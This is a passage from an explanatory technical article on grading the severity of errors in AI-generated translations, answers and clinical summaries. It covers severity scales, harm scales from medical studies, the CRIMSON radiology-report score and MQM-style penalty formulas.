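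Severity levels work best when they are all defined by the same criterion, applied to the same reader. If the definitions rely on words such as "serious" and "significant", each annotator has to decide where one level ends and the next begins. Wang's definitions are more concrete in the middle of the scale. At 1.5, someone acting on the claim might reach a modestly wrong conclusion, and at 2.5 they would be clearly misled.

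An anchor example shows where a level applies. Dou and colleagues gave their workers one for each level:

- Level 1: a text calls a man named Paul "she".
- Level 2: a text about cats has "emoticons" where it should have "emotions", so the reader has to guess the meaning.
- Level 3: a passage that should be about people's online image instead advertises a custom poster and makes no sense.

Examples are most useful when they look alike but belong at different levels. The prompt that Nguyen and Zang wrote for their model judge includes two errors that each change a single digit. Changing "13th floor" to "23th floor" is level 3, because "23th" is malformed and alerts the reader, who still can't recover the right number. Changing a birth year from 1999 to 1989 is level 4, because the sentence still reads normally. Another level 4 example changes a meeting time from 3pm to 8pm, and the reason given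 in the prompt is that nothing else in the sentence indicates the right time.

A scale for clinic summaries could ask what a doctor who has never met the patient would wrongly believe after reading one.

| Level | Effect on the doctor | Anchor example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | None; another writer might choose different words | "Is desirous of continuing treatment" |
| Minor | A distraction, or a false belief about something that does not matter | An invented drive to the clinic |
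| Major | A false or missing belief about something the doctor needs to know | The wrong date for the last blood test |
| Critical | A false belief about a central instruction or fact | A daily dose instead of a weekly one |

The guidelines should add pairs of errors from the same category, such as an invented drive and an invented blood test result. A medical team may prefer to define the levels by harm to the patient, which requires a different scale.

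The lowest severity level lets annotators record a doubtful case instead of having to either ignore it or count it as an error. Freitag and colleagues use a "neutral" level, which does not affect the score, for a reviewer's preferences. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (RATE, 2025), the lowest of five levels covers "negligible or arguable errors".

Worked examples also help model judges find errors. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) gave judges two annotated translations chosen to cover most error categories and severity levels. The share of experts' major errors that GPT-5.2 found rose from 52.9% to 63.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash improved by about 15 percentage points each. The examples did not consistently make the judges' own "major" grades more accurate. The share of errors graded "major" that matched a major error in the experts'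 annotations rose from 66.3% to 67.8% for GPT-5.2 but fell by about six points for the other two judges.

The quality of the examples matters too. Compared with having no examples, GPT-5.2 found errors more accurately with examples that several experts had discussed and agreed on, but slightly less accurately with examples from a public translation competition.

### How many levels raters can use

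Most schemes for grading individual errors have between two and five levels. Wang's has nine, from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and each has a definition and three worked examples. In a pilot study, the human rater reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels. The rater seldom used 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, and the model judges used them even less often.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings on three numerical scales. Agreement was generally highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale, although this varied by task. The ratings did not specifically measure error severity, so the result supports a short severity scale only indirectly.

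Annotators may also rarely use the ends of a scale. In the RATE annotations that Popov and colleagues collected, levels 1 and 5 together accounted for about 11% of the marked errors. Those translations were of high quality, so a rarely used top level may still be useful. A critical level is worth keeping if a single critical error would make someone reject the text.

The top severity level needs a definition suited to the task. Freitag and colleagues dropped "critical" because whether an error is critical usually depends on how the translation will be used, and they were evaluating translations with no particular use in mind. They expected raters to find it easier to separate actual errors from imperfections than to separate major errors from critical ones.

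Four levels (preference, minor, major and critical) are a reasonable default. Evaluators who need only two can merge them afterwards. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a model judge that grades errors on four levels. Software then converts the lower two to minor and the upper two to major. Keeping the original levels let the team remove one source of false alarms. The judge often mislabeled ordinary changes in word endings as inconsistent terminology and usually graded them level 1, so the system discards level 1 terminology inconsistencies but keeps other level 1 errors.

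### Why the category should not fix the severity

Huang and colleagues use a fixed table to set severity, which leaves annotators less room to disagree. The correlation between annotators was 0.86 on 20 documents.

Consistent grades can still be wrong. In the table, a false time expression and a false descriptive detail absent from the source are both critical. If the patient in X had actually come by bus, the false claim that the patient drove could receive the same grade as the error in the daily dose. Yet Huang and colleagues define a critical error as one that makes the content unfit for use.

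Across the ten systems tested, the table also classed only 94 errors as minor, compared with about 4,850 as major or critical. Most of the errors were omissions or unnecessary additions, which count as minor only if they affect just a function word, such as a preposition.

Nguyen and Zang tested how much context matters when rating the severity of character errors. They calculated the average severity of each kind of error, such as "v" for "y", and compared these averages with readers' ratings of about 85 errors in each of three languages. The correlations were 0.64 in English, 0.29 in Vietnamese and 0.73 in Chinese. For a judge that read the whole line for each error, they were 0.81, 0.66 and 0.82. In the case of "strategicallv", the average for that kind of error was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the judge rated this error 0.25 and readers rated it 0.20.

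Wang's scale has a milder form of the same problem. Three raters classified the errors in a sample of answers by cause and found that fabrications made up none of the errors at the lowest severities but 39% at the highest. Wang concludes that severe errors differ in kind from mild ones. The scale's definitions guarantee part of this pattern, because they place even a localized fabrication at 3.5. A fair test would have raters grade the consequences of each error without considering whether the model had invented the information.

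A category can still suggest a starting level, provided that annotators are free to change it.

### Equal error rates with unequal severity

Severity grades do not always change how models rank. When Dou and colleagues multiplied the length of each error span by its severity, the ranking stayed the same. *ERRORQUAKE* tested whether models that make errors equally often also make equally severe ones.

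A language model wrote 10,000 questions in eight subjects, including law, biology and finance, at five levels of difficulty. The hardest level included trap questions meant to make models confidently invent facts. Wang gave the questions to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two model judges scored each answer, and no model judged its own answers. If the two scores were within one point, the final score was their average. Otherwise, a third judge scored the answer and the final score was the median.

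The judges did not agree closely. Their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.55, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the average of three human raters on 519 answers. The judges also exaggerated small faults. An expert reviewed 340 answers that had received 2.0, the level for a substantively wrong claim, and thought 33.5% deserved no more than 0.5. Some of those answers were correct but hedged, rounded differently from the reference answer, or worded with a synonym such as "emperor" for "king".

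Wang summarizes the severity of a model's errors with a formula from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀ *N*(*M* ≥ *m*) = *a* − *bm*

*N*(*M* ≥ *m*) is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, *a* reflects how many errors there are in total, and *b* is how steeply the number falls as severity rises. If *b* is 1, the number falls to a tenth with each additional point of severity. A smaller *b* means severe errors make up a larger share of the total.

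Of the 210 possible pairs among 21 models, 31 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% confidence intervals for *b* that did not overlap. The number of such pairs rose to 85 with scores that Wang describes as a human consensus.

The paper's main example is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral 14B both gave faulty answers to about 58.6% of questions, and their *b* values of 0.66 and 1.12 suggest that DeepSeek's errors are more often severe. But the judges' scores imply almost exactly the same number of errors at 3.0 or above, about 4,260 per million questions for each model. At 2.5 or above, DeepSeek had fewer, about 11,000 against 18,300. The two *b* values describe different parts of the scale because the method chooses a separate starting level for each model's slope. In the full results, DeepSeek's starts at 0.5 and Ministral's at 2.5.

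Direct counts are better evidence for the general finding. Fifty-eight pairs of models with similar error rates differed significantly in how often they produced errors rated 3.0 or above. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next 80B, for instance, had error rates of 60.7% and 59.2%, but in an earlier run of 4,000 questions, the judges gave 3.0 or more to 39 of Llama's answers and 13 of Qwen's. Since judges overrate errors, the three-to-one ratio is more informative than the counts.

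Other results also make *b* a poor basis for choosing a model:

- Merging the nine levels into five almost destroyed the ranking of models by *b*, leaving a correlation of 0.16 with the original. The ranking therefore depends on fine distinctions that raters did not make reliably.
- Larger models seemed to have a higher share of severe errors, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and *b* among models of the standard design. When every slope started at 1.5, the correlation became +0.84, which implies the opposite.
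- Values of *b* from easy questions did not predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models, and too low by more than that for the other 17.

Evaluators should therefore report the number of errors at each level as well as the total, and test for severe errors on questions as hard as those the model will be given in use. The study covers models with 3 to 37 billion active parameters and excludes reasoning models, so it does not show how large these differences are among the strongest current systems.

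### Major errors that annotators find but underrate

Annotators can find an error and still grade it too low. In the October 2026 study by Popov and colleagues, three professional translators independently marked errors in each of 600 English–Russian translations, using RATE's five severity levels, of which 4 and 5 count as major. The researchers used two of the three annotations as references and compared the third expert's annotations and those of several models with each reference.

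| Annotator | Major errors found | Found and graded 3 or higher | Errors graded major per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 65.3% | 54.0% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 61.3% | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.2% | 56.8% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8% | 56.8% | 1.09 |

The gap between the first two columns of figures shows how often an annotator found a major error but graded it 1 or 2. The third expert did this with about one in six of the major errors they found. Among the models, the share ranged from about one in six for Gemini to one in five for Claude.

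Popov and colleagues conclude that both experts and models underrate major errors. Part of this apparent underrating is probably ordinary disagreement, because the comparison starts from errors that a reference expert had already graded major, and another expert can easily grade those lower but hardly higher. The two reference experts each graded about 1.1 errors per translation as major, only slightly more than the third expert did. About a third of the errors that the third expert graded major did not match a major error in the reference annotations, so the experts disagree in both directions.

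GPT-5.4 called more errors major than the experts did, so general leniency does not explain the models' results either. It still gave low severity grades to many errors that the experts considered major. Telling it to be stricter might also raise its grades for minor errors.

A second annotator should grade each error without seeing the first annotator's grade. If the two grades are more than one level apart, the annotators can discuss the error and add it to the guidelines as an anchor example.

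### Severity as an expected value

A model judge usually returns a single level, which hides how close the decision was. Nguyen and Zang instead use the probability that the judge assigns to each possible answer. Their judge answers with one digit from 0 to 4. If *p*ₖ is the probability of digit *k*, the severity is

*s* = Σ (*k*/4) · *p*ₖ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄)

The denominator removes any probability that the judge gave to other outputs. The result is the probability-weighted average of the levels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

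Suppose a judge gives one error a 60% chance of being level 3 and a 40% chance of being level 4. Its severity is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85. A second error has a 90% chance of being level 3 and a 10% chance of being level 2, so its severity is 0.725. Both would score 0.75 if the judge reported only the most likely level.

The main benefit of the expected value is that it breaks such ties. Nguyen and Zang divided the errors into three bands of severity, and the most likely level left 70% to 81% of pairs within a band tied. Over all the errors, the expected value correlated slightly better with readers' ratings than the most likely level did in Vietnamese (0.66 against 0.63) and Chinese (0.82 against 0.77), but slightly worse in English (0.81 against 0.85). The readers used the same definitions as the judge, so these correlations show that the judge applied the definitions much as people did.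 They don't show that severity should mean ease of repair.

The formula assumes the levels are equally far apart. Going from a cosmetic error to an obvious misspelling adds 0.25, and so does going from an error the reader can detect to one that leaves no sign. Many evaluators would consider the second step much larger.

This assumption can change how errors rank by severity. An error that the judge considers equally likely to be level 0 or level 4 scores 0.5, the same as one that is certainly level 2. If the evaluator valued level 2 at 0.2 and kept levels 0 and 4 at 0 and 1, the uncertain error would still score 0.5, but the certain one would score 0.2. Averaging the numerical grades of several human annotators relies on the same assumption.

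Evaluators should therefore store the judge's probability for each severity level as well as the average. They can then recalculate severity with different values for the levels, and send an error to a person if the probability is split between harmless and severe.

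## Grading errors in medical text by harm

A medical team usually wants to know what would happen to the patient if nobody corrected an error, which depends on how bad the outcome could be and how likely it is. In summary X, the daily methotrexate dose and the missing penicillin allergy could each be fatal. The wrong dose would endanger a patient who followed the summary, but the missing allergy would do harm only if a doctor relied on the summary and prescribed penicillin. A team that graded only the worst possible outcome would give both errors the same grade.

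### What changes the grade

The same error can matter more for one patient than for another. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), a scoring method for chest X-ray reports, gives the example of calcium deposits in the aorta. A report can leave these out for a 75-year-old, because they are an expected part of ageing, but at 25 they are unusual and may need follow-up. The indication (the reason for the examination) also matters. Leaving out a small lung nodule is more serious if the doctor ordered the scan to look for cancer. Annotators therefore need the patient's age and the indication as well as the text.

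The risk from an error also depends on later review, but most harm scales grade an error by what would happen if it were left uncorrected, so the grade doesn't depend on who checks the text. Clinicians catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites research in which human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

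But checking is often incomplete. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who edited it removed the false entry, but the sixth, who was the least experienced, left it in.

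The risk from a type of error is roughly how often it occurs, times the fraction of those errors that reviewers miss, times the average harm those missed errors do. A harm grade covers only the last of these. Reviewers find omissions particularly hard to notice, so an omission can be riskier than an invented statement with the same grade.

### Harm scales for clinical notes

The simplest scale has two levels. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, call an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. Doctors checked 450 clinic notes, most of them written by GPT-4, against transcripts of the consultations. They graded 44% of the 191 hallucinated sentences as major, but only 16.7% of the 1,712 omitted sentences.

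Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. That is true of an individual error, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product drafts medical notes.

"Major" can mean anything from a change of treatment to a death, so the team also graded the consequences of major errors on five levels, from minor to catastrophic. The scale comes from medical device regulation. The death of one patient is "major", and only harm to several patients can be "catastrophic". An error in a single note usually affects one person, so it would rarely reach the top level.

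The framework combines an error's consequence with a likelihood, which the team calculated from how often errors occurred in each batch of 25 notes. The likelihood measures how often the software makes an error, not how likely the error is to hurt the patient.

Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, kept the two basic levels and dropped the other five because they thought a rehabilitation summary was unlikely to lead directly to death or permanent disability. They also classed as major any error that could cause problems in planning rehabilitation, managing risks or handing over care. By this standard, 10 of the 19 hallucinations in 11 summaries were major, including five of the six fabrications. Because the definition is broader and the sample small, this share is not directly comparable with the 44% that Asgari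 and colleagues found.

Other studies use longer scales. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians assessed 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted from their own appointments. They rated each concern from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm). Examples from the study show how they used the scale:

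- **1:** an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's ability to use a computer;
- **2:** electrocardiogram results reported as echocardiogram results;
- **3:** a false statement that the patient was taking methadone;
- **4:** a false statement that the patient had diabetes;
- **5:** a false statement that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

Physicians rated 119 of the 142 concerns from 1 to 3 and the other 23 at 4 or 5. Those 23 occurred in 19 notes, or 5.3% of the sample. Physicians rated 22% of hallucinations at 4 or 5, compared with 11% of omissions. Each physician knew the patient and could judge the error in context, but nobody checked whether physicians used the levels in the same way. Of the 960 drafts with editing data, physicians left 15% unedited, so errors they missed could reach the record.

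Taylor and colleagues also converted the ratings into a quality score. Each of four error types contributes 1 − 0.2 × severity, for a maximum of 4. A note whose only error is a level 5 hallucination scores 3. A note with a level 2 omission and a level 3 hallucination also scores 3, although only the first note poses an imminent danger.

Some hospital studies use a scale from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), adapted from one published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), one emergency physician applied it to the errors in 100 summaries by GPT-4. The mean score was only 0.57, even though three errors scored 4 or higher. The highest score, a 6, was for attributing a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was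 migraine. The other two errors were omissions that scored 4. One summary left out the activation of the hospital's emergency stroke response, and another left out a measurement of eye pressure.

In that study, hallucinations had the lowest mean score, at 0.42, compared with 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies. This seems to conflict with the two studies of clinic notes, but Williams and colleagues counted statements that contradict the record as inaccuracies, while Asgari and colleagues counted them as hallucinations. Also, 15 of the 48 hallucinations filled gaps where identifying details had been removed from the records, which would not happen with complete notes.

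Total harm can also fall without a significant change in mean severity per error. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) compared notes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on five simulated cases, using an adapted version of the same agency's scale. The mean severity was 0.61 for the older model and 0.53 for the newer one, which was not a significant difference. But the older model made about 32 errors per case and the newer one about 20. Multiplying the mean by the number of errors gives roughly 20 harm points per case for the older model and 11 for the newer.

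The three physicians in that study agreed more closely on severity (kappa 0.91) than on whether each piece of information was correct, partly correct, missing or invented (0.58). They apparently found it harder to decide what counted as an error than to grade its severity. But most errors had little or no potential for harm, so the study provides little evidence of how well raters can separate serious errors from fatal ones.

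### Harm in medical advice

A summary can be checked against a record, but medical advice has no source text that lists everything it should contain. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by grading possible actions in advance. Wu and colleagues adapted 100 cases from questions doctors had sent to specialists, and compiled 4,249 actions an adviser might recommend, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9.

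| Rating | Meaning | Harm if the advice gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The adviser should recommend the action | Severe, moderate or mild harm from omitting it |
| 4 to 6 | The balance of benefit and harm is uncertain | No harm grade |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The adviser should not recommend the action | Mild, moderate or severe harm from recommending it |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops a level. This prevents one unusually cautious physician from making an error count as severe, but it also downgrades errors that two physicians considered severe and the third considered moderate. The scale cannot mark an action of uncertain value as high-stakes, because the middle ratings carry no harm grade.

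Depending on the system, AI advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Recommending nothing could have done so in 37%. This baseline is useful because readers cannot tell from an error rate alone whether a patient would be better off without the advice.

Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors in the medical advice, close to their 77% share of major errors in the clinic notes that Asgari and colleagues studied. The first figure may be somewhat too high, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

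Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24 in their overall score. They chose these weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of models. This stability isn't evidence that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

*IatroBench* (2026) also finds more harm from omissions than from bad recommendations. Across six models, average harm scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 for omissions and never exceeded 0.61 for recommendations. Claude Opus assigned these scores and was also one of the models tested. It received the lowest harm score for omissions, so a check by another judge or by physicians would be valuable.

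NOHARM's physicians considered only medical harm. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses a panel of language models to grade seven dimensions, including psychological harm, economic harm and harm to the patient's autonomy. A panel of models is cheaper than a panel of specialists, but its grades still need to be compared with clinicians'.

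### Hallucination rates and clinical consequences

The hallucination rate can be much higher when every hallucination counts equally than when only those that might change treatment count. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained a hallucination, but only 13.0% contained one that they classed as clinically consequential, such as a description of a nonexistent treatment protocol. The table gives percentages for each model.

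| Model | Any hallucination | Clinically consequential |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 16 |

Much of the difference comes from references that the researchers could not verify. Llama gave 10.8 references per answer and Claude gave 3.0. The researchers found no record of 48.9% of Llama's references and 15.8% of Claude's. A model that cites fewer sources tends to have a lower overall hallucination rate, even if its clinical advice is no better.

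Allaf and Ozcan say the two measures rank the models differently, but only DeepSeek and GPT-4o change places, and their scores are close on both. The gap between the best and worst models changes more, falling from 27 percentage points to 6, partly because consequential errors are rarer. In relative terms the gap grows, since Llama's rate is 1.4 times Claude's for all hallucinations and 1.6 times for consequential ones.

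No two models differed significantly on consequential errors after correction for multiple comparisons. However, a test with 100 questions had only a 56% chance of detecting a six-point difference, so the models may still differ in safety.

The sevenfold ratio depends on several of the researchers' choices. They assigned most severity levels by category instead of having clinicians grade each answer, so an invented protocol was always consequential and an invented appliance never was on its own. Under other definitions, the ratio ranged from 2.1 to 7.9. Forty-five of the questions contained something fictitious, such as a non-existent bracket system. These questions accounted for 60 of the 65 consequential answers, partly because the rule for invented protocols applied only to them. With fewer trick questions, the rate of consequential answers would probably have been lower.

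The overall rate also depends on the method, falling from 89.8% to 74.2% when answers no longer count as hallucinated merely because the search for a reference failed. Evaluators should therefore state the definition they used for each rate they report.

### How CRIMSON scores a report

CRIMSON combines harm grades with the patient's age and indication. It compares a generated chest X-ray report with a radiologist's reference report. GPT-5.2 extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and gives each a weight. CRIMSON ignores normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they mention.

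| Finding | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax, a dangerous build-up of air around a lung |
| Actionable but not urgent | 0.5 | Lung nodule |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib in the neck |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related changes in the spine |

The model then looks for findings that are false, missing or described incorrectly. For findings that appear in both reports, it checks eight attributes:

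- location or side;
- severity or extent;
- shape and other visible features;
- measurements;
- degree of certainty;
- underinterpretation;
- overinterpretation;
- change over time.

An attribute error has a weight of 0.5 if it could alter the patient's care and 0 otherwise. For example, a measurement error counts only if it exceeds 2 mm for a nodule smaller than 6 mm, or 4 mm for a larger one. Calling a "small" finding "large" also counts, but calling it "tiny" does not.

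Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of matched finding *i*, and *E*ᵢ the total weight of its attribute errors. The credit for all matched findings is

*C* = Σ *w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *E*ᵢ)

Let *W* be the total weight of the findings in the reference report and *F* the total weight of the false findings. If *W* is greater than 0, the raw score is

*S* = (*C* − *F*) / *W*

A missing finding earns no credit but still counts towards *W*. If *W* is 0, the raw score is 1 when *F* is also 0, and −*F* otherwise.

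The final score equals the raw score if that is 0 or more. A negative raw score becomes −*A* / (1 + *A*), where *A* = *F* − *C*, so the final score stays above −1. A perfect report scores 1. If the reference contains findings with positive weight, a report that describes a normal chest scores 0, because a radiologist could have started from a blank template with the same result.

### A pneumothorax on the wrong side

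Suppose the reference report contains an urgent pneumothorax and an actionable nodule, so *W* = 1.5. The generated report puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side, omits the nodule and adds a false finding with a weight of 0.25. The wrong side is an attribute error, so the credit for the pneumothorax is 1 × 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.667. The score is (0.667 − 0.25) / 1.5, or about 0.28.

The table shows how the score changes with the treatment of the pneumothorax. In every row, the nodule is missing and the minor false finding is present.

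| Pneumothorax in the generated report | *C* | *F* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Wrong side, counted as an attribute error | 0.667 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Missing | 0 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Wrong side, counted as one missing and one false finding | 0 | 1.25 | −0.56 |

Two-thirds credit for a partly correct finding makes sense if a radiologist will check the report against the image. Baharoon and colleagues point out that such a finding still directs the radiologist's attention to the abnormality, which a missing finding would not do.

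If another doctor might act on the report without seeing the image, the credit is too generous. That doctor could put a chest drain into the healthy side while the pneumothorax goes untreated. The last row of the table then better reflects the likely harm, because the report omits a real emergency and includes a false one.

The formula also penalizes attribute errors proportionately less in urgent findings. A significant attribute error always weighs 0.5, so an urgent finding reported on the wrong side keeps 67% of its credit, an actionable one keeps 50% and one that is not actionable keeps 33%. If the penalty equalled the weight of the finding, each would keep half its credit. Half might still be too much credit for a finding on the wrong side, so users could make an exception for urgent findings and count this error as both a missing finding and a false one.

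Scores for different patients are even harder to compare. A report that describes a normal chest when the patient has a tension pneumothorax scores 0, while one that wrongly describes an extra rib in a healthy patient scores −0.20. The first error could be fatal, yet it receives the better score. Summing the error weights would rank the two correctly, with 1 for the missed pneumothorax and 0.25 for the extra rib.

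### Weighted and unweighted counts on ReXVal

ReXVal is a set of chest X-ray reports in which six radiologists counted the errors they considered clinically significant. Baharoon and colleagues used 50 cases, each with four candidate reports chosen to score well on different automatic measures. The table shows Kendall's tau between CRIMSON's results and the radiologists' counts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A tau of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

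| Measure used to choose the reports | Unweighted errors | Weighted errors | Full CRIMSON score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.73 (0.61–0.83) | 0.78 (0.67–0.86) | 0.68 (0.54–0.79) |
| BERTScore | 0.72 (0.62–0.80) | 0.80 (0.71–0.87) | 0.71 (0.60–0.80) |
| RadGraph | 0.73 (0.61–0.83) | 0.77 (0.67–0.85) | 0.61 (0.45–0.75) |
| BLEU | 0.74 (0.61–0.84) | 0.78 (0.69–0.86) | 0.67 (0.54–0.79) |

Weighting raised the correlation by 0.04 to 0.08, and the intervals overlap in every row. Because both counts come from the same cases, the overlap doesn't rule out a real improvement, and a test of the paired differences would be more informative. On the reports chosen with BLEU, the unweighted count from GREEN, an earlier evaluator based on a language model, had a slightly higher correlation than CRIMSON's weighted count, at 0.80.

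ReXVal cannot show whether the weights are right, because the radiologists' total counts every significant error once, whether it is a missed tension pneumothorax or a missed nodule. CRIMSON's weighting may have helped mainly by giving benign findings a weight of 0, which removes errors that the radiologists would not have counted. The full score also gives credit for correct findings, which the radiologists' total leaves out, and this may partly explain why it did worse than either count.

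Baharoon and colleagues also created two tests. In one, RadJudge, CRIMSON ranked the reports in the same order as radiologists in all 30 cases, while the best of the other measures matched them in 10. But the team built those cases around the distinctions that CRIMSON was designed to make, such as ignoring normal findings and adjusting for age.

RadPref is a better test of severity because three radiologists rated the overall quality of each report from 1 to 5. Across 100 pairs of reports, differences in CRIMSON's scores matched differences in those ratings more closely than any other measure's did. But CRIMSON differs from the other measures in many ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of its weights. Comparing weighted and unweighted counts of the same errors against the RadPref ratings would isolate that effect.

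## Combining errors into one score

The way an evaluator combines errors can change which of two texts ranks higher. Suppose another model writes a 200-word summary, Y, of the same clinic visit. X has one critical error, one major error and three minor ones. Y has no critical errors, two major ones and eight minor ones.

### The weighted sum

Most schemes add up penalty points. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give the standard formula:

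*P* = Σ *n*ᵢⱼ × *s*ⱼ × *t*ᵢ

Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of errors of type *i* at severity level *j*, *s*ⱼ is the weight for that severity level, and *t*ᵢ is the weight for that type. The table compares X and Y with every type weight set to 1. It lists severity weights in the order minor/major/critical, and fewer points are better.

| Severity weights | X | Y | Better summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1/1, a plain count | 5 | 10 | X |
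| 1/5/10 | 18 | 18 | Tie |
| 1/5/25 | 33 | 18 | Y |
| 1/5/25, counting X's repeated dose error twice | 58 | 18 | Y |

The last row shows how much the counting rules matter when the weights are steep. Marking the second wrong dose as a separate error gives X another 25 penalty points, as many as five extra major errors would. With weights of 1/5/10, the same decision would break the tie, 28 to 18.

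Flatter weights give results closer to a plain count. The system in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* adds up its judge's grades, which run from 1 to 4. If minor, major and critical errors scored 2, 3 and 4 on this scale, X would have 13 points and Y 22.

Type weights adapt the score to a purpose. Lommel and colleagues suggest weighting accuracy above style in legal texts, and giving style more weight in marketing. The wrong dose, the missing allergy and the invented drive in X are accuracy errors under MQM. Doubling the weight for accuracy would raise X's total from 33 to 64.

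That adjustment makes sense if annotators grade severity without a particular use in mind. If they have already graded the dose error as critical because it could harm a patient, a higher weight for accuracy counts the same concern twice. *LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for translations to and from Arabic dialects, gives every error type a weight of 1, which is the safer default. An exception needs a specific reason. For instance, Freitag and colleagues give a minor punctuation error a penalty of only 0.1 points because such errors don't change the meaning and software can easily correct them.

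### Length, caps and floors

A long text has more room for errors, so evaluators usually divide the penalty by the number of words. *Error Span Annotation* points out that without this step, repeating a passage together with its translation turns a score of −10 into −20, although the translation is no worse.

Dividing penalties by length works better for translation than for summaries and long answers, because a translator has little control over length, while a model writing a summary can choose it. If the model padded X with 200 accurate but useless words, X's penalty per word would halve. Evaluators can avoid rewarding padding by comparing total penalties when all the summaries have the same source. When the sources differ, they can divide by something the model cannot change, such as the length of the source or, much as CRIMSON does, the number of facts the summary should contain.

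The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Suppose a 50-word answer and a 950-word answer each have five penalty points. The first has 100 points per 1,000 words and the second about 5, so the average of the two rates is about 53. Dividing the ten total points by the 1,000 total words gives 10 points per 1,000 words. Averaging the rates suits an evaluator who wants each answer to count equally, and dividing the totals suits one who wants each word to count equally.

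A cap can also change a ranking. If an evaluator applies Freitag and colleagues' limit of five errors to a whole summary, all of X's errors still count, but five of Y's minor errors don't. With weights of 1/5/10, Y's penalty falls from 18 to 13 and the tie disappears. A cap on points makes the score less sensitive to counting rules. With weights of 1/5/25 and a maximum of 25 points, X scores 25 whether the annotator counts the dose error once or twice. However, this cap also hides the difference between one critical error and several.

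Many scales also have a floor. Magdy and colleagues calculate

score = max(0, 100 × (1 − *P* / *L*))

where *L* is the number of words. With a critical weight of 25, one critical error gives any sentence of 25 words or fewer a score of 0, and further errors cannot lower it.

### MQM's three scoring models

Lommel and colleagues describe raw, calibrated and non-linear scoring models, which convert the weighted sum *P* into a score in different ways.

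The **raw model** subtracts the penalty per 100 words from 100:

raw score = 100 − 100 × *P* / *L*

With weights of 1/5/25, X scores 83.5 and Y scores 91. Both scores are low for this scale, where pass thresholds are very close to 100. A client who accepts five penalty points per 1,000 words of legal text needs a threshold of 99.5, and one who accepts 28 points in user-written technical help needs 97.2. People find such numbers hard to interpret, and an organization with several kinds of text has to remember a different threshold for each.

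The **calibrated linear model** lets every kind of text have the same pass mark. The evaluator chooses a pass mark *M* and the number of points *A* that is acceptable in 1,000 words. The score is

calibrated score = 100 − (1000 × *P* / *L*) × (100 − *M*) / *A*

Suppose the pass mark is 85 and 20 points per 1,000 words are acceptable. Each point then lowers the calibrated score by 15/20, or 0.75. A text with 15.6 points per 1,000 words scores 100 − 11.7 = 88.3 and passes. Calibration makes the score easier to read, but it doesn't change which texts pass or how they rank, as long as *A* and *M* are the same for all of them.

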